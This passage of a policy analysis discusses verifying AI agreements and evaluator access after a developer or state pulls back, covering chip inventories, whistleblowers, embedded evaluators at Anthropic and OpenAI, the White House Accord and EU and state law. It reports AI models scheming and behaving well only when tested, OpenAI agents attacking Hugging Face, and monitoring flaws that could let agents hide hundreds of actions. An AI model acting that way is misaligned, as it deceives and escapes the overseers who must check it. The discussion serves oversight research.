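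After a state withdraws, other parties can still estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Exporters' sales records would show how many of the best machines the state had bought before it withdrew, and satellites would show the floor area. These machines are much rarer than chips and harder to smuggle, so a count of them should stay accurate for longer than a count of chips. This estimate becomes unreliable once the state can make its own machines.

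A supplier embargo would also be harder to use if the United States left. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the country already has many of them. The other members might persuade the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan to withhold chipmaking machines, memory or finished processors, but this would hurt the members' own chip supply too, and Washington could retaliate in the same market. An embargo is one of the strongest tools the others have against a small state without its own chip industry.

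### Insiders

Someone who works on a training run can report things that satellites can't show, such as its purpose and how far it has progressed. Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowing as a national technical means and point to an American programme that pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers helped to expose Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The company paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

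That programme works under a government that wants the information. After a withdrawal, the government itself has something to hide, and it can treat a report to foreigners as espionage. A reward from abroad doesn't protect an informant's family at home. Wasil and colleagues recognise that determined states may block employees from contacting the verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these can't continue once the verifier loses access. The most likely sources after a withdrawal are people who emigrate or were already spying.

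According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Both factors probably become less favourable to whistleblowing after a state withdraws. As training becomes more efficient, it needs fewer chips and therefore fewer staff, which leaves fewer possible informants. Some employees who would have reported illegal cheating may also see nothing wrong with a programme that their government has openly chosen.

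Outsiders would have trouble checking what an informant told them. The hashes that inspectors collected can help verify leaked logs only of work done before the exit. For a later run, the other parties have to check whether the log is consistent with the state's known chips and power supply. If a log showed 10^27 operations in a month and the state was known to have 50,000 chips, either the log was forged or the state had a very large hidden cluster.

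### What a count of operations misses

Developers can increasingly train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider this a serious problem for any rule that exempts small sites, because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. It is also one reason they prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Splitting a run makes each site harder to see but doesn't reduce the total number of chips, so a complete chip inventory is as useful as before. Satellite imagery becomes much less useful, because the 45 MW cluster would become seven sites of about 6.5 MW, each too small to detect reliably.

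A state also may not need another large run. Training a finished model further, or letting it compute for longer when it answers, can add abilities with a small fraction of the original computation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement therefore sets a separate limit on further training. Koopmanschap and Barten list this limit as 10^23 operations, which the 32,000 chips in the example would reach in a little over two hours.

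Satellite images, shipment records and chip inventories would not reveal two hours of work on machines the state already owned. If the state left with a strong model, it could improve that model repeatedly without building anything or buying chips. The other parties would find out what the model could do only by testing it themselves or seeing someone use it.

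## Checking model evaluations when the developer controls access

Anyone with an account can test a model that its developer sells to the public. Those tests don't cover the unreleased models that developers run internally or the training records that might explain why a model behaves as it does. An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to see either, and the developer can withdraw it.

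Other parties can rely on an evaluation only if the evaluator tested the model that is in use, the tests revealed what it can do, and the published report includes everything important. Counting chips raises similar but milder problems, because manufacturers publish a chip's maximum speed, and satellites and sales records give a rough check on the total. Outsiders have no comparable check on the abilities of a model they can't run.

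### Which model did the evaluator test?

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and each behaves somewhat differently. OpenAI writes that it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company says it gave assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. Early access gives evaluators more time, but the developer may keep training the model, so the results may not apply to the version that customers get.

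Evaluators have known this for years. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which examined GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that it couldn't reliably judge the risk without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour).

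A product name may not identify which version of a model was tested. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online comment that the team had tested a version called gpt-5-thinking, and agreed it would be good to specify this.

A hash of the weights would help check whether customers are using the model that an evaluator tested. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and records the hash of its weights. In June, the chips that serve customers sign a statement giving the hash of the weights they have loaded. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same, and nobody outside the company had to see them to confirm it.

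If the hashes differ, outsiders can't tell whether the developer corrected a trivial fault or taught the model to write malicious software, so the evaluator needs access again. Even if the hashes match, users may be able to get more or less from the model than the evaluator did, because that also depends on the hidden instructions it receives, the tools it can use, the filters around it and how long it computes before answering. The developer could include those settings in the hash, but the hash would then change even more often.

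A hash also cannot show that the developer has no other model. The developer could run a stronger, untested model on different chips while the public service passed every check.

### A failed test proves little

A test of a model establishes only the minimum the model can do, whereas a chip count establishes the maximum a developer can compute. If the model breaks into a practice network, it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

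The number of runs also affects whether an evaluator detects dangerous behavior. Suppose a model would take some dangerous action in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator limited to 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. The developer often supplies those runs. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units of text that models read and write).

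Safeguards on a public model can also hide its capabilities. If the model refuses a question about biological weapons, the evaluator doesn't know whether it could have answered. To find out, the evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the weights are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to such versions for joint tests in 2025, as iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* describes.

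A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found behaviour consistent with "scheming" in controlled tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. A scheming model would have reason to behave well whenever it detected a test, so good test behaviour is weak evidence against scheming. An evaluator can get better evidence by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use inside the company, but the developer controls those records.

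### What the published report leaves out

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds, so they have to rely on someone who has read both versions. METR (2026) filled this role for Anthropic when it reviewed a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. METR had the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's public reasons for them.

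For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of its questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). This is a reasonable check on what Anthropic wrote down, but a much weaker check on whether it wrote down everything relevant, since Anthropic also answered the questions. The text was also still changing, so METR (2026) updated its review to cover changes it expected in the public report and promised another update if the actual changes affected its opinions.

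Evaluators sometimes notice that evidence is missing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, investigated with OpenAI's permission. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

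The amount of material was another obstacle. According to Mother Jones, the researchers wrote that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A developer's power to refuse future access can therefore affect a report even while the evaluators still have access.

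METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, followed a more formal procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and review non-public evidence on how well each company could control its AI agents. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about all four.

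According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the participating companies approved which non-public evidence METR could release but had no editorial control. METR could therefore publish a criticism that a company disliked, but the company could refuse to let it release the non-public evidence behind it. Readers would then have to trust METR, which is better than trusting the developer, but they couldn't verify the criticism themselves.

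### The September pledges and Anthropic's tiers

After details of the Hugging Face attack came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more access and independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

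Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

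On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

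Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). This can make disclosure more complete, because an engineer who can speak freely may mention a problem the evaluator didn't know to ask about.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access Anthropic is developing. In the middle tier, evaluators receive less information but can still publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights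 afterwards.

Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. An evaluator in that position could lose revenue as well as access if the relationship ended. METR refuses payment, which removes at least one source of pressure.

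### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that study AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access varies with what each evaluation needs and includes some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

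Apollo has the most detailed public terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

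Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find a log that shows it, Apollo can't report the claim. It can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

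| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | No end date in CNA's report | Four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Pre-approved staff; others after Apollo informs OpenAI |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
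| Response to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions |

The other three have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

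Critics accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he has a grievance, but he also knew the earlier arrangement well.

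OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

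The critics are right that these terms aren't employee-like access. An employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, which makes it harder to argue that no developer could provide it. But the comparison between the two companies depends on which evaluators are compared. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas Apollo can publish its reports subject to redactions and to limits on using what employees tell it. Neither company has offered every evaluator what its chief executive described in September.

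### Do developers act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looked for public evidence that evaluations change what companies and governments do. The researchers collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. They judged that 179 of these findings met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the evaluation. Documented influence on government policy was only slightly more common. Of a slightly larger set of 211 findings, 40 had some such influence, and only one led to binding action.

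The 86% probably overstates how often developers ignore findings, because a company that quietly fixes a fault counts as not responding. But outsiders can't verify a quiet fix, and they may also be unable to verify a public one. In a trial of embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

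The Belfer study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, like those in food, drug and transport regulation. These procedures would make evaluations more useful, but they would also give developers a stronger reason to end evaluators' access, since a developer that can ignore findings has little to lose by allowing evaluations.

### When the access ends

A developer can end a fixed-term arrangement by declining to renew it. If Apollo's four-month pilot with OpenAI began on the day it was announced, it runs out in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI would then break no promise by ending the arrangement. Apollo had argued on 1 October, in a post that Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) links to, that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify a developer's safety claims, and a single four-month pilot would not be persistent.

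CNA's report on METR's position at Anthropic contains no notice period, conditions for termination or rule on what METR may keep. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but a budget doesn't oblige either company to maintain access. Apollo's published terms, as Mowshowitz reports them, cover redactions and employee statements but not early termination.

It is also unclear whether an evaluator could announce that it had lost access. METR may question redactions publicly, and Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but neither right clearly covers a termination. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, whether the evaluator could speak might depend on whether the termination itself counts as confidential. An agreement could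 avoid this dispute by having the evaluator publish a short monthly statement that its access is unchanged, so readers would notice if one were missing.

Records are a bigger problem. During their trial at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers used company-issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Evaluators who work this way leave most of the evidence behind when they go. The UN's nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iran, where cameras went on recording but Iran kept the recordings.

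A developer can end access quickly over a commercial dispute. Shortly after the joint safety tests of 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic would still allow access for evaluation and safety purposes. OpenAI was a competitor, so this isn't a close precedent for a nonprofit evaluator. But it shows that a developer can exempt evaluation from a wider cut-off, and an agreement could require that exemption in advance.

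A government can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the US government switched off Fable, Anthropic's best model at the time, and allowed its release again by early July, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). There is no good evidence that the suspension interrupted foreign evaluators' work, but a similar order could stop an evaluator abroad from testing a model even if the developer wanted the tests to continue.

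### Three months before a successor

Suppose a developer has hosted evaluators for a year. In February, the evaluators test its current model, an early checkpoint of that model's successor, and the system that monitors both. The developer ends their access on 1 March and releases the successor on 1 June.

| Finding in February | For the current model | For the successor in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
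| It can break into a practice network | Holds | Likely, but untested |
| It failed to plan a biological attack | Holds only for the methods tried | Lapses |
| The early checkpoint showed no deception | Doesn't apply | Lapses |
| The training examined didn't reward deception | Holds for that training | Lapses for later training |
| The monitor missed some hidden actions | Holds until the monitor changes | Unknown |
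| The developer handed over complete records | Holds for those records | No evidence |

Once evaluators lose access, findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability go out of date sooner than findings that it has one. A successor usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities, so if the current model can break into a network, other parties should expect the new one to be able to as well. But the current model's failure at a task gives them little reason to expect the successor to fail. A failure by the early checkpoint is only slightly better evidence, since the developer had three more months to train it after the evaluators left.

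If the developer still let its chips sign statements, outsiders could use the recorded hashes to confirm that customers of the current model were using the weights that the evaluators had tested in February. For the successor, the hashes would confirm only that the weights had changed.

Findings about monitoring can go out of date even sooner. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's system as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. They published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the trial ended. Reviews of company reports also take time. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. If a developer ends access three months before a release, the evaluators may still be writing about the previous model.

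Public evidence of outside review can be missing even while a developer is cooperating. SecureBio had published a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment when it later evaluated the chemical and biological risks of its model Mythos 5.1. The paper calls for independent verification because Anthropic's assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and Anthropic itself had become less confident in it.

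An agreement could reduce the damage from a withdrawal by tying evaluators' access to model releases instead of dates. For example, the developer might promise evaluators access until they have tested the next major release and published the results. The developer could still break that promise, but it could no longer end access just before a release and claim that the agreement had expired.

On 1 June the evaluators could also buy ordinary access to the successor and start testing again from outside. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement. The evaluators would soon learn some of what the model can do, but much less about how the developer trained it, whether the monitor works, or which stronger models the company uses internally.

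Testing without the developer's involvement appears to be rare. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks only three as having no company involvement. All three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose developers had released the weights publicly and can't take back the downloaded copies. A company that keeps its weights secret can close an evaluator's account, and METR would then need someone else's access to continue.

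## Company pledges and legal duties when a developer pulls back

A developer that shuts out an evaluator may be breaking a law, a contract or a public pledge. A government can enforce the law and the evaluator can sue over the contract, but nobody can make a company keep a pledge that it openly gives up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main joint safety commitment of the leading American AI companies, is a pledge.

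### Six signatures and four commitments

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four things that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems
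2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them

The Accord sets no penalty and names no agency to supervise the companies. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company may read the results. A company could therefore pass or fail an audit without the public learning the result.

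The companies and the administration agreed on a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes.

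These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, since outsiders can see on 1 January whether a company has announced a process and named an auditor. They will find it much harder to see how much the auditor may examine. One company could hire a small firm to read its written policies while another gave its auditor free access to its training systems, and both would meet the deadline.

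Some of the largest AI companies never joined the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### If one signatory left

The Accord has no withdrawal clause or notice period, so a signatory could leave by announcing it or by no longer taking part. The signatory's auditor would have rights only under its contract with the signatory, not under the Accord. Reports the auditor had already written would stay private unless that contract allowed publication.

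If one company withdrew, the text would still commit the other five. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the final commitment, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. No company's promise depends on the others keeping theirs. This is better drafting than a pledge to act "as long as our competitors do", which would let all six stop after one left.

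But the remaining companies would have little to lose by following the first one out. They don't receive one another's audit reports under the Accord, so they would lose no information by leaving. Staying gives them public trust, the regular meetings on safety standards, and perhaps goodwill from an administration that prefers self-policing to regulation. If the administration stopped caring, all six would lose that goodwill at once.

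The companies also can't easily punish one that leaves themselves. If the other five agreed to stop doing business with it, they could face an antitrust claim. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

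Ordinary American law does apply to a signatory that stays and lies, because it forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. A company that told its shareholders an independent auditor had approved its controls, when no auditor had, could face a lawsuit or a government investigation. A company that left openly would not be making a false statement about its future conduct, though its earlier statements could still be false. The law therefore gives companies some reason to leave such a pledge openly rather than violate it secretly.

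### Pledges that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

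OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. The newsletter *Transformer* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

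Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

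This reasoning is sound for one company. If a careful developer stops while three careless ones continue, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the industry works. The objection is that the developer with the weakest protections also sets the pace when everyone else lowers theirs in response.

Suppose four developers each test a new model for twelve weeks before release, and the first cuts its testing to four weeks. The second competes directly with the first, and its policy allows it to match any direct rival, so it cuts to four weeks as well. The third ignored the first company's cut because the two sell to different customers, but it competes with the second, so it cuts too. The fourth would also have ignored the first company's cut, but it follows the third.

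OpenAI's fourth condition slows this down. If each company must test for at least a week longer than the rival it is responding to, the four companies end up testing for four, five, six and seven weeks, still well short of twelve. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves, so a temporary lapse by one company could lower standards for much longer.

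Without disclosure, OpenAI would also struggle to meet the condition that it rigorously confirm the change. It needs to know what safeguards its rival used, and if the rival won't say, OpenAI must either keep to its own standard or act on a guess. Verified disclosure would prevent false alarms, but it would also give a company the proof it needs to use the clause.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition, but it expanded its disclosure in the same document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy includes a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules on redactions, and external review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit into this scheme. This is only one company, but the case is consistent with the earlier argument that a disclosure rule is easier to keep than a limit when rivals are gaining.

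Anthropic can revoke the new duties just as it could the old one. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company issued four more versions between April and July 2026. The frequent revisions may only mean that the company is learning, but anyone who wants to know what it has promised has to check which version is in force.

### Does voluntary disclosure wear away?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the best long-running measure of what AI companies choose to publish. The researchers give each developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as whether it discloses how much compute it used for training, where its data came from, what risks it tested for and how people use the model.

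The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The rise and fall may partly reflect which companies were scored, since this differed between editions. The 2025 edition added xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also scored below average. Six developers appear in all three editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
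| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their average fell by only 11 points, compared with 17 for the full index. Four of the six still scored higher than they had in 2023. Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most transparent of the six in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025.

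The method changed as well. In 2023 the researchers scored whatever information they could find in public. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and the developers revealed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise. The 2025 edition replaced or tightened many indicators, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

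The fall is therefore moderate evidence that voluntary disclosure erodes, though the changes varied by company. IBM, which was not in the first edition, rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's score halved. If one developer's silence gave all the others reason to follow, their scores should have moved together more than they did. The index also counts companies' statements without verifying them.

### Refusing the EU's code of practice

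The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.)

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

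The voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't have to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. By refusing, Meta gave up a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission had warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. But Meta's duties under the Act did not change. If it offers a new model in Europe that took more than 10^25 operations to train, it must evaluate the model and report serious incidents, just as a signatory must.

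xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It can therefore rely on the code for its risk assessments, but has to demonstrate in its own way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. A signatory that left the code tomorrow would be in Meta's position, or in xAI's if it left only part of it. The withdrawal would change how the company proves its compliance, which is a far smaller loss than when a signatory leaves the White House Accord.

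The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with powers that evaluators invited by a company don't have. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine providers, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

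Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's powers don't yet apply equally to every model Europeans use. In early December, the Commission had held those powers for only four months. A company that disputes a fine can challenge it in the EU's courts.

OpenAI separates its legal duties from its pledges. It presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its practices meet new legal requirements, including the EU code and California's frontier law. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI abandoned every voluntary practice, it would still have to meet the legal requirements covered in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

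### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and inform the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

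A large developer in California writes its own framework but can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. It can lawfully weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. A company could therefore still use a clause that lets it weaken its framework in response to rivals, but it would have to publish the change, which would make the weakening easier to notice.

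New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on similar self-reporting, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. New California laws, signed in October 2026, create a process for validating AI auditors. That should help a developer or its customers find a competent auditor, but validating auditors does not oblige a developer to hire one.

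The difference between self-reporting and audit rules matters most when a developer pulls back. Under a self-reporting rule, a state learns of a false report only if an employee, a customer or an incident exposes it. Under an audit rule, someone outside the company has to check before anything goes wrong. A developer that dismisses its auditor would have to find another, though it might choose a lenient one. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers considering mandatory audits are trying to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

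### How a developer can get out of a legal duty

| Commitment | How a developer can end it |
| --- | --- |
| White House Accord | By announcing that it has left |
| Its own safety policy | By rewriting it, with public notice where California's law applies |
| EU code of practice | By leaving the code, though the AI Act still applies |
| EU AI Act | By leaving the EU market, or getting the law changed |
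| State frontier laws | By leaving the state's reach, or getting the law struck down, repealed or overridden |

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It therefore binds a Californian or Chinese developer that wants European customers, whether or not the developer consents.

How strongly this binds a developer depends on how much profit it makes from those customers. Suppose a developer has an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion, earns 15% of it in the EU and keeps a fifth of that as profit. Its EU profit is €600 million a year, which is also the largest fine it could receive (3% of €20 billion). If it left the EU to avoid one such fine, it would be no better off in the first year and €600 million worse off in every later year. It would probably stay and comply, either immediately or after paying a fine.

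If the same developer earned only 2% of its turnover in Europe, its profit there would be €80 million a year, and the largest fine would equal seven and a half years of that profit. Leaving would be cheap compared with the fine, and the developer might even prefer leaving to handing over its source code. A state-backed developer that doesn't care about profit would have even less reason to stay.

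Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its licence for the 2025 Llama 4 models does not let EU-based companies use them directly, though Europeans may use products that others build with them. Keith reports that Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, has warned that some services may also leave US states where compliance becomes too difficult.

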